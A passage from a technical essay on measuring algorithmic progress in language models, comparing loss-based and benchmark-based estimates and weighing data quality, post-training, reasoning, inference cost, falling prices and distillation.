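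They also reviewed 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. That figure overstates the problem for threshold estimates, because the tasks they count as irregular include some with sudden improvements, which are hard to forecast but don't undermine the invariance argument. The argument does have difficulty with tasks on which scores fall, or show no trend, as loss improves. The setup also affects whether a task looks irregular, since CommonsenseQA has an irregular trend in one study and a clean one in another.

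Some changes to the training data don't alter the relation between loss and task performance. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares models trained on repeated text with models trained on paraphrases of it. On every task, models of 14 million to 600 million parameters fall on a single curve of performance against loss, whether they trained on repeats or paraphrases. Paraphrasing keeps the subject matter much the same, which may be why it doesn't shift the curve.

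A single average loss is probably too crude a summary when the mix of subjects changes. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) predicts benchmark accuracy from losses on many kinds of text, and needs more than 200 validation sets for an accurate fit. The study by Ho and colleagues measured perplexity on only three test sets.

### Different scores from the same data

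For recipes that share their training data, the invariance argument works fairly well but not perfectly. Lourie and colleagues (2026) varied the architecture and training settings of models with up to 268 million parameters, all trained on FineWeb-Edu. Models with equal loss had similar scores on the multiple-choice tasks they tried. But there are exceptions among larger models:

- *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a wide model of 64 layers with a narrow one of 256 layers, trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide model has a clearly lower training loss but does slightly worse on tasks.
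- *Nexus* (2026) describes a change to the optimizer that improves task scores while leaving the pretraining loss nearly the same.
- *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) tests different strengths of weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small. A version of OLMo-2-1B with the usual strength has a pretraining loss of 2.609. Two versions with stronger weight decay have losses of 2.621 and 2.706, but do noticeably better after fine-tuning, which is further training on particular tasks.

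If the reducible loss is again about 1, the last of these differences, from 2.609 to 2.706, is equivalent to losing about 60% of the training compute. The strongest weight decay would therefore count as a serious mistake in a loss study but as progress in a benchmark study of the fine-tuned models.

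## Data quality

Training data affects how well a model with a given loss does on benchmarks. If developers have mainly been improving their data, benchmark studies should therefore find faster progress than loss studies. Several experiments suggest that data quality does have this effect, but the effect is too small to explain the difference between estimates of 3x and 16x a year.

### What a filter does to the loss

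Most training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that includes a lot of spam, menus and badly extracted fragments. Developers often train a small classifier to distinguish a reference set of good documents from ordinary web pages, then keep only the pages with the highest scores.

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) tested this method by training 350-million-parameter models on increasingly strict selections from one web corpus. Every selection was large enough that no model had to repeat data. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but the loss on the reference set usually fell at first and then rose. With two of the reference sets, some strict selections gave a higher loss than no filtering.

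This happens because the classifier favours pages that resemble the reference set but not the ordinary web. Some text in the reference set does resemble the ordinary web, though, and the filtered pages contain little such text for a model to train on. When the team split one reference set into tenths by classifier score, stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the top tenth and sharply raised it on the bottom tenth. The top tenth was also the most similar to the ARC-Easy questions.

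For example, suppose a test text is 70% articles and 30% forum chatter. A model trained on unfiltered pages has a loss of 3.2 on the articles and 2.0 on the chatter, for an average of 2.84. A model trained on filtered pages has losses of 3.1 and 2.5, for an average of 2.92. The second model predicts articles better and will probably do better on an exam, but the filter would appear to be a step backwards in a loss study because the average loss is higher.

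Using a separate test text for each corpus doesn't solve the problem. The loss has two parts:

loss on a text = entropy of the text + divergence of the model from the text

A language model's loss on a text is the sum of the text's entropy, which is irreducible and differs from text to text, and a divergence, which is the extra loss from the model's errors. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.5 on held-out pages from its own corpus and another has a loss of 3.0 on pages from a different corpus. The first model may be better, or its corpus may have lower entropy because it contains more repetitive text, such as product listings.

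### Old and new corpora under one recipe

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) kept the model and training procedure fixed and changed only the corpus. The team scored each model on 22 tasks and rescaled the results so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score is 100. This table shows results for models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 28.8 billion tokens. For the last column, the team replaced a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, computer code and Stack Exchange posts.

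| Web corpus | Score with web text only | Score with curated sources mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| RedPajama (web part) | 24.0 | 25.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 29.9 |

C4 is the oldest of the four corpora, and DCLM-Baseline is the team's own. Adding curated sources helped the three weaker corpora but hurt the best one, so a source widely considered high-quality can be worse than the web pages it replaces.

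Much of DCLM-Baseline's lead comes from a classifier that keeps the top 10% of pages. The classifier's reference set consists of instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Models with 7 billion parameters scored 3.5 points higher with this reference set than with a more conventional mix of Wikipedia, books and web pages, though some of that advantage may come from choosing text that resembles the tests. In a separate experiment, extracting the text from web pages more carefully raised the score by 3.4 points.

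We can use the team's larger runs to convert these points roughly into compute. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 38.7 after training on 0.14 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and 41.9 after training on twice as many. With 0.14 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, it scored 44.1. If each further doubling added 3.2 points, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu would need about 3.2 times the compute to match the one trained on DCLM-Baseline. The same calculation for MMLU gives a factor of 2.1. Both corpora date from 2024, so an estimate of yearly progress can depend heavily on the corpus chosen to represent the year and the benchmark chosen to measure the gain.

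The team also compared a model trained on 0.28 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline with Meta's Llama 2 7B, a model of the same size trained on 2 trillion tokens. The new model scored 5 points higher on MMLU and about the same on the 22 tasks, with a seventh of the compute. Llama 2 came out less than a year earlier, so this could be counted in a catch-up study as sevenfold progress in a year. That would overstate the contribution of data, because Meta trained Llama 2 7B on about 14 times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens. Much of that extra compute would have improved performance more if used to train a larger model.

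### Millidge's argument

Forecasters usually attribute any improvement that compute doesn't explain to algorithms. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argued that much of it comes from data and that forecasts should treat data separately. Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Llama 2 with nearly the same architecture and training setup. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to a dataset that is bigger and much closer to the skills that benchmarks measure. Developers also pay heavily for such data, and Millidge puts the yearly revenue of two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each.

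Anson Ho finds the data-quality argument plausible. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. Tenfold progress a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which seems too much for their algorithmic differences to explain. But Ho isn't convinced that better data explains the rest, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data (text written by other models) still find very fast progress.

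Millidge's evidence is mostly professional experience. The Qwen3 example can't isolate the effect of data quality, because Alibaba also used many more tokens and did more post-training. The other main evidence is a thought experiment. Millidge expects that a model of GPT-4's size would be much worse than GPT-4 if trained on GPT-3's dataset, even if that dataset were enlarged to match GPT-4's, but nobody is known to have trained such a model.

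A reader who shared the essay first cited the study by Gundlach and colleagues in its support, then withdrew the claim. The first version of that study attributed all but about a factor of 3 of the 22,000-fold gain to specific algorithmic changes, which would leave little for data. Another reader replied that the 22,000-fold figure is based on loss, so it may include little of the progress from better data. One of Gundlach's co-authors agreed that loss and task performance have no simple relationship, and added that the team doesn't claim data accounts for the remaining factor of 3.

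That reply seems largely right. Better data can lower perplexity a lot when it resembles the test text, as adding Wikipedia did for WikiText scores. But a data filter that improves scores on exam-style benchmarks may not lower perplexity, so the small remainder is weak evidence against Millidge, whose argument is about benchmarks.

Millidge also suggested settling the question by training models with old and new recipes on old and new datasets, using the same amount of compute for each. Patel and Han later ran such an experiment, though with much smaller models than Millidge had in mind.

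### Patel and Han's experiment

Patel and Han chose one published model recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the corpora from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens, from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb is drawn from much larger web crawls and filtered with more sophisticated methods.

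They trained models at five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, all with GPT-2's tokenizer and the same context length. For each budget and combination of recipe and corpus, they tried several model sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from the training corpus. Loss is a fair guide here because the models being compared share a corpus. They compared different corpora by their models' scores on the ten OLMES benchmarks.

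The table shows the compute-equivalent gains at the score that the 2019 version reached with 10^19 FLOP. The ranges for the yearly factors are one standard deviation.

| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Total gain | Yearly factor (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 (1.19–1.29) |
| Corpus | 12.0 | 1.51 (1.45–1.57) |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 (1.49–1.65) |

The gain from data is 3.24 times the gain from model recipes. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, data accounts for about two-thirds of the sum of the two separate gains. This supports Millidge's argument, at least for small models and fairly easy tests.

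Newer versions didn't always score better. The Pile scored much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because it includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, which help little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. A coding benchmark might well reverse the order. The GPT-NeoX recipe also scored worse than GPT-2's at 10^19 FLOP, although it had a lower loss on FineWeb-Edu. Patel and Han suspect noise in the benchmark scores.

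### Why the gains don't multiply

If the two gains were independent in compute, they would multiply to about 44, but the measured joint gain is 15. Patel and Han nevertheless describe the improvements as mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and found that adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each corpus explains 88% of the variation in scores.

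When two improvements each add a fixed number of points to a score, the equivalent reductions in compute multiply only if every tenfold increase in compute raises the score by the same amount. Suppose a new recipe adds 3 points at every budget and a new corpus adds 6, while the old recipe and corpus together gain 6 points between 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP. Matching the old score at 10^19 FLOP takes 3.2 times less compute with the new recipe alone and 10 times less with the new corpus alone. Using both adds 9 points. If the old score rises by 6 points with every tenfold increase in compute, 9 points are equivalent to 1.5 such increases, or a factor of 32, which is the product of the two separate reductions.

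If the old curve is steeper below 10^18 FLOP, at 12 points per tenfold step in compute, the first 6 points still equal a full step, but the other 3 equal only a quarter of one. The joint gain falls to a factor of 18, although the improvements still add up exactly in points.

A bend in the curve probably isn't the whole explanation. For gains of 12.0 and 3.7 to combine into 15, the curve would have to become about six times as steep just below 10^18 FLOP. It seems more likely that the effects of recipe and corpus on the score stop being additive in smaller runs. The newest recipe and corpus together match the old score with only about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, well below the budget at which Patel and Han checked the pattern. Models that small score close to chance on the harder tests, so a better recipe may add fewer points. Each of the 49 combinations was also trained only once, so some of the discrepancy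 could be noise.

### Slower than the perplexity estimate

Patel and Han's joint rate of 1.57 a year is benchmark-based, but it is well below the perplexity-based rate of about 3. They attribute the gap to improvements that help only in larger runs or with longer texts, and to better tokenizers, which they didn't test. They also point to their corpora, which are mostly different selections from Common Crawl, so the experiment leaves out text from new sources, material written by experts and synthetic data. They warn that other recipes, corpora or benchmarks could give quite different numbers.

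Some researchers argue that much of the research on models was never meant to save compute. Many architecture changes keep large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Such a change can be essential at 10^25 FLOP but show no gain at 10^19 FLOP.

The experiment also leaves out the two changes behind most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues measured, the switch to the Transformer and the correction of Kaplan's rule for choosing model size. GPT-2 is already a Transformer, and the experiment uses the best model size for every recipe.

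The experiment allows a rough estimate of how much of the gap data could explain. If none of the 1.51-fold yearly gain from data shows up in perplexity, and it multiplies fully with the 2.8-fold gain that Ho and colleagues measured, the benchmark-based rate would be about 4.2-fold a year. That is close to some of the slower benchmark estimates but far below 16 or 60. For data to explain the fastest estimates, the kinds of data that Patel and Han left out would have to matter much more than the kinds they tested.

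### Filtering with more compute

The gains from filtering may shrink as training runs grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on random samples of Common Crawl and on filtered versions of the same samples. They trained for increasing lengths of time, repeating the text when it ran out, and measured the loss on three other collections of text. With the smallest sample, of 670 million tokens, filtering helped when compute was scarce. But models with at least 330 million parameters, given enough training, reached a lower loss when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of five filtered versions.

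Large models could even learn from text that looks useless. The team added web pages with their words shuffled, in amounts that reached at least twice that of the ordinary text. A model with 15 million parameters got worse, but one with 330 million eventually did better with most of these additions than without them. Shuffled pages still show which words tend to occur together, and a large enough model seems able to learn this without getting worse at predicting normal text.

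The larger the pool of text, the longer a model must train before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample to overtake a model trained on the RefinedWeb version, but about ten passes over a 10-billion-token sample. Extrapolating to a 240-trillion-token collection from Common Crawl, the team predicts that training on unfiltered text would overtake training on text filtered with RefinedWeb's filters at around 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs so far.

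Forethought cites this work as evidence that some improvements become less valuable with scale, unlike the switch to Transformers. But the experiments mainly show what happens when good text runs out. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens of the smallest sample, so a run of 10 billion tokens would repeat them about 700 times. Filtering still helps in larger runs when filtered text is plentiful. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports significant improvements on eight tasks for models trained on 172 billion tokens. Mohri and colleagues also relied mainly on loss, which can understate how much a filter improves benchmark scores.

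But the supply of good text is limited. The full DCLM-Baseline corpus has 3.8 trillion tokens, enough for a training run of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter. Developers with more compute have to repeat the text, find or generate more, or accept pages that the filter rejected. They will probably loosen their filters long before training runs reach 10^30 FLOP.

Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which would make their 12.0-fold gain smaller at scale. But their runs were too small for the size of the corpus to matter much. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 1.8 trillion tokens by the same rule, or 200 passes over OpenWebText. Replacing that corpus with a modern one would therefore save far more compute in a large run than in a small one, even if filtering contributed nothing.

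### GPT-2 for $73

The nanochat project by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, aims to match GPT-2's benchmark results as cheaply as possible. Its target is GPT-2's score of 0.2565 (here on a scale from 0 to 1) on the same 22 tasks that Li and colleagues used. *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (Karpathy, 2026) puts the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 at about $43,000. In January 2026, nanochat passed GPT-2's score after about three hours on eight H100 chips, at a cost of about $73. The cost had fallen by a factor of about 600 over seven years, or a factor of about 2.5 per year.

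Much of that saving is not algorithmic progress in the sense of lower training compute. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses how the total might divide:

| Source of the saving | Guessed factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Optimisation for the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

These factors multiply to 600 because Byrnes chose them to fit the total. The hardware figure has some support, since the 30% yearly improvement in FLOP per dollar that Byrnes cites compounds to a factor of about 6 over seven years. The other three are guesses, and Byrnes says the split wasn't checked in detail.

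Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations. If the guesses are right, the two together reduced it 40-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year, which is close to Patel and Han's 1.57. The nanochat run used 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP, so GPT-2 would have needed about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP. With 1.5 billion parameters, that means about 190 billion training tokens, or about 20 passes over a dataset the size of OpenWebText. This is plausible for 2019, but it can't confirm the split between algorithms and data.

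A later change to nanochat gives more direct evidence about data. In March 2026, Karpathy replaced FineWeb-Edu with ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia, and the training time fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, he had already tried several other datasets without success. The new result is an average over seven runs, three of which fell short of GPT-2's score, so the exact saving is uncertain. He also made the model slightly smaller when he switched datasets, though according to the log, the dataset was the big change.

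Validation loss also fell, from 0.746 to 0.719 bits per byte, but according to the log the two figures aren't comparable because the validation text changed with the dataset. The nanoGPT speedrun avoids this problem by keeping its dataset fixed, which also means that no record there can come from using a better dataset.

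## Post-training and compute spent at inference

Post-training could explain more of the gap than better pretraining data does, because benchmark scores include its effects and the perplexity records don't. It can raise scores a lot while adding little to training compute. But part of the gain comes from models writing much longer answers, which uses more compute at inference.

### How scores can rise without a lower loss

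A pretrained model predicts the text that usually comes next, which may not be the text a user wants. Many web pages list exam questions one after another, so a question may be more likely to be followed by another question than by an answer. Suppose ordinary text continues with another question 70% of the time and with an answer 30% of the time, and a model predicts exactly these probabilities. Its average loss at that point is 0.61, the lowest possible. Instruction tuning then teaches the model to answer 99% of the time. The model becomes far more useful, but its average loss on ordinary text at that point rises to 3.23, because it now gives only a 1% probability to another question, which follows 70% of the time.

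If one token in a thousand involves a choice like this, the average loss over the text rises by less than 0.003. Perplexity would barely change, but the model might go from failing a question-answering test to passing it.

Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect, because it rewards correct answers whatever the text looks like. People rarely publish their false starts and corrections, so a model that learns to include them in its reasoning may solve more problems without getting better at predicting published text.

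### Gains from individual techniques

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses published results to estimate how much extra pretraining compute would match the benefit of each technique. Where a small model with the technique beat a larger model without it, the ratio of their training compute gave a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, math and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the benefit was equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training compute. On question answering, the lower bound is only 7, because the larger model in that comparison took 7 times as much compute as Toolformer.

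Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. The table shows some of them.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of pretraining compute) | Inference cost (multiple) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, math and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| Putting solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | None | 5–50 |
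| Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a second model | Over 26 on a math benchmark | 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science and math text | About 5 in science, over 67 in math | 10% | 1 |
| Following instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | 1 |

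InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on examples of people following instructions and then on human preferences. Its gain is large because extra pretraining teaches a model little about following instructions. On some other language tests the gain was over 130, and on many there was none. A benchmark-based estimate of the progress from the same technique could therefore be almost any size, depending on the test.

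These gains also can't be multiplied to get a yearly rate. Multiplying ten fivefold gains would give a factor of almost 10 million, but many of the techniques help on different tasks, and those that help on the same task may overlap, as the architecture changes did in the ablation experiments. Developers also tend to report results on the tests where their technique works. Davidson and colleagues put little confidence in any single figure, and they didn't estimate the techniques' combined gain.

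### The first reasoning models

Reasoning training is a stronger candidate because it helps on many tests. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated its value by comparing OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, with GPT-4o, which they think was probably o1's starting point. They fitted a sigmoid curve relating benchmark scores to pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models. From this curve, they estimated how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1's score, then divided that by the amount it actually used.

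On GPQA Diamond, the gain was about 9-fold for o1 at its highest reasoning setting. A similar comparison of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave gains between 1-fold and 100-fold, with a central estimate of about 10-fold. That comparison assumes Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed.

The gain between the Claude models can also be roughly split between training and longer thinking, because users can turn the newer model's extended thinking on or off. Each contributed about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold gain would be about 3.2-fold from each. Turning on extended thinking multiplied the number of tokens the newer model wrote by 10 to 20. But even with it off, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one, so some of the gain attributed to training probably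 came from longer answers.

The curve does not account for improvements in pretraining between successive GPT models. It therefore attributes some of the effect of better pretraining methods to compute, which makes the gain from reasoning look too small. Ho and Berg also had few models, and some benchmark questions may have been in the training data.

Reasoning training produced essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection, and very little on a test of creative writing and one of guessing where a photo was taken. Scores on most others rose by more than 5 percentage points. The gains were largest in areas such as math, where developers can train models easily because a computer can check the answers. An index with many math and coding tests will therefore show more progress from reasoning than one with many writing tests.

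### A one-off gain in a yearly rate

Suppose pretraining improves threefold a year, and reasoning training adds a single tenfold gain. If a study covers two years, including the switch to reasoning, the total gain is 3 × 3 × 10, or 90-fold, which is about 9.5-fold a year. That is 3.2 times the yearly rate from pretraining alone. A study covering only the year of the switch would find 30-fold progress, while one covering eleven years, like the perplexity record, would find 3.7-fold progress a year. After the switch, the rate returns to threefold a year unless something similar follows.

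This arithmetic could reconcile the loss-based rate with many of the benchmark-based ones, but it doesn't fit all of Scher's results. The records for scores of 35 and 40 begin on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, so R1 is almost certainly the first model in both. The compute needed for those scores then fell at rates of 26× and 17× a year until September. The switch to reasoning had already happened, so it can't explain these rates, even after allowing for the upward bias in records of this kind, but better reasoning training might.

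There is some reason to expect further gains. Davidson and colleagues found that researchers had repeatedly improved on techniques such as step-by-step prompting, and that some techniques worked only once models were large enough. In August 2025, Ho and Berg expected high returns to reasoning training for at least another year.

The evidence for a continuing yearly rate of progress from post-training is much weaker. Epoch AI's 2026 survey found only one estimate, an informal figure of threefold a year from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it. Multiplying this by threefold yearly progress in pretraining gives ninefold a year, close to Ho's own guess of tenfold for all training. The match is weak evidence, because both Anthropic's figure and Ho's are guesses.

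Some of the improvement since o1 may also have come from using more compute for post-training, but developers can't keep increasing this without greatly raising total training compute. If post-training takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to the total. Another tenfold increase brings it level with pretraining and adds 82%. A third multiplies the total by 5.5. A study that counts only pretraining compute would attribute any improvement from all three increases to algorithmic progress.

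### Uncounted training compute

The correction for this is simple if the amounts are known. Express each model's post-training compute as a share of its pretraining compute. Then:

corrected gain = measured gain × (1 + old share) / (1 + new share)

If the share is the same for both models, no correction is needed. The table applies the formula to the two-year example above, assuming the older model had negligible post-training.

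| New model's post-training share | Total gain over two years | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 82 | 9.0 |
| 100% | 45 | 6.7 |
| 1,000% | 8 | 2.9 |

Post-training compute equal to 10% of pretraining compute barely changes the estimated gain. If the two are equal, the total gain halves, but the yearly factor falls by less because the comparison covers two years. Post-training would have to use several times as much compute as pretraining to bring the yearly factor close to 3.

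The available figures suggest that accounting for post-training compute requires only a small correction for most models up to 2025. In the work that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, fine-tuning usually took less than 1% as much compute as pretraining. Ho and Berg thought the early reasoning models had most likely taken less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built from. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher puts post-training's share below 10% for the vast majority of the models studied, without giving evidence, and names xAI's Grok 4 as an exception.

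The share has probably grown since then at the leading companies. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse this fall in compute. If the share has grown, benchmark studies of 2026 models could need a much larger correction than Scher's did, but developers publish too little about post-training compute for outsiders to estimate a trend or calculate the correction reliably.

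### Two Qwen models

Scher checks the fast rates by comparing two Alibaba models. Qwen2.5-72B uses all of its 72 billion parameters for every token, and Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months later and uses about 3 billion parameters per token. After adding 10% for post-training, which is probably too much, Scher estimates that the older model took 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the newer one 7.8 × 10^23, an elevenfold reduction.

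The base models, which have had no post-training, score about the same, so pretraining alone seems to account for the elevenfold reduction in training compute. Post-training then added a further improvement. With reasoning turned on, the newer model clearly beats the instruction-tuned version of the older one, despite using less training compute.

At that pace, the compute needed would fall about 46-fold a year. One pair of models over 7.5 months can't establish a yearly rate, especially since Scher chose them partly because both were near the frontier of compute efficiency. Only the newer model is a mixture-of-experts model, so that change in architecture could account for much of the reduction. Alibaba also trained the newer model partly on the outputs of larger Qwen models, whose compute this comparison leaves out. Still, the pair is evidence against the idea that benchmark-based rates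 are high only because of post-training.

### Longer answers in place of more training

A model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so writing more tokens takes more compute. That extra compute can partly substitute for a larger training run, but it has to be spent again for every answer.

For example, suppose a model with 90 billion parameters takes 10^24 FLOP to train and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, while a model with 30 billion parameters takes 10^23 FLOP to train and solves the same problem in 20,000 tokens. Each answer takes 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP from the first model and 1.2 × 10^15 from the second. The second model saves 9 × 10^23 FLOP in training, but its longer answers use up that saving after about 880 million problems. A catch-up study would record a tenfold gain regardless of how many problems the model solves. A group that wants to solve a few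 thousand hard problems would keep nearly all of the saving, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could use it up within days.

Scher and Rohin Shah disagreed about how much this matters. Scher used each reasoning model's score at its highest effort and argued that an answer costs little compared with what a malicious user could afford, citing a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah replied that training compute was a good proxy for the cost of a capability until reasoning models arrived, and that the cost of running models still matters for the hardest tasks that are economically useful today. Using highest-effort scores suits a study of how dangerous capabilities spread, but it is much less suitable for a study of what most users can afford.

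*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the improvement in benchmark scores came with more expensive answers. It looks at models that offered the best score for their price when they were released. On GPQA Diamond, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 with the cost of running the test held constant. Holding cost constant made less difference on a set of practice problems for a math competition, where it lowered the yearly rise from 2.6 to 2.2, and on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, where it lowered the rise from 1.1 to 0.89.

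About half of the progress on one test, and 15 to 20% on the others, accompanied higher spending. In the capability index of Ho and colleagues, the faster growth since 2024 implied 13-fold progress a year. Removing 15% of that growth lowers the rate to about 7-fold, and removing half lowers it to 1.7-fold. The lower figure is certainly an overcorrection, because larger models cost more both to train and per token, and the equation for the index already subtracts the growth in training compute. The share also depends on the sample. Among the seven models that set new records on GPQA Diamond, holding cost constant made no difference.

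### Falling prices

Prices give another measure of progress, based on different quantities:

price of an answer = tokens written × operations per token × price per operation

The last term includes the cost of chips and electricity and the seller's profit or loss. The formula doesn't include training compute. A company may try to recover its training costs, but competitors can prevent this.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025, using the lowest available token prices. For the models with the best scores for their price, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on the math problems. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, it fell 4.6-fold and 4.7-fold a year. The team used open-weight models to limit the effect of falling profit margins, because sellers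 of these models can't easily charge much more than their costs.

They then divided by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware, assuming that the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by 30% a year. This left about 3.2-fold progress a year. The title of the source they cite instead gives a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar, which would mean dividing by 1.3 and would leave about 3.6. The choice of models is a larger source of uncertainty. When the team included every open-weight model and not just the best-value ones, the adjusted GPQA figure was 0.85, which means no progress.

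In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) later arrived at a higher estimate, finding that the price of a fixed score on five benchmarks of math, science and games had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, which a version of OpenAI's o3 could reach for about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could reach it for 0.04 cents a question.

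Prices fall 75-fold a year when models first reach a score, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first companies to reach a score can briefly charge extra for it, in which case part of the early fall is a shrinking profit margin. The 13-fold figure includes changes in margins and hardware, so it is not directly comparable with the threefold figure that Gundlach and colleagues got after removing those changes.

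*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower fall. Its September 2026 version combines 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores and estimates that the price per token at constant model quality fell about 2.1-fold a year over 2025 and 2026. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price per token fell.

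| Estimate | What the price is for | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Scher | A million tokens, from the cheapest model with a given index score | 37-fold (median) |
| Roodman | A fixed score on one of five benchmarks | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A fixed score on GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, with open models only and hardware gains removed | 3.2-fold |
| Zhu | A token from a model of constant quality | 2.1-fold |
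| Zhu | A completed task | No fall |

Studies of the cheapest model again find faster progress than studies of the whole market. Counting tokens instead of completed work can also reverse the result, as it does for the two Qwen models. Scher estimates that running the Artificial Analysis index cost about $3.40 with the older model and $38 with the newer one, or $151 at Alibaba's own prices. The newer model generated about 60 million tokens, compared with 8.5 million for the older one, but it probably needed only about a third as many operations because it uses so few parameters per token. It also took less compute to train, even though it cost more to run.

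Training and inference compute can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a developer replaces a model of 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, with one of 10 billion parameters that needs 20 trillion tokens to reach the same score. Each token costs a seventh as much to generate, but training takes twice as much compute. Progress would be sevenfold in a study of prices but negative in a study of training compute.

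Whether training efficiency or inference efficiency matters depends on the forecast. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips. The number of automated researchers depends on inference efficiency, so Tadepalli starts from the price-based estimate of 3.2-fold a year. That estimate comes from a small set of open models over a short period, so Tadepalli pools it with three training-based estimates and gets 2.5-fold, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, more than knowing all the other inputs together. But pooling helps only if training efficiency and inference efficiency improve at similar rates, and developers who train small models for longer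 to make them cheaper to run deliberately give up training efficiency for inference efficiency.

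## Distillation and the cost of catching up

The elevenfold saving between the two Qwen models does not count the compute used for the larger models that helped to train the newer one. Catch-up estimates in general have the same problem, because a developer trying to match an existing model can often use it as a teacher.

### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns from the one token that actually came next. In distillation on output probabilities, the student learns from the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible token. It minimises:

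distillation loss = −Σ p(token) × ln q(token)

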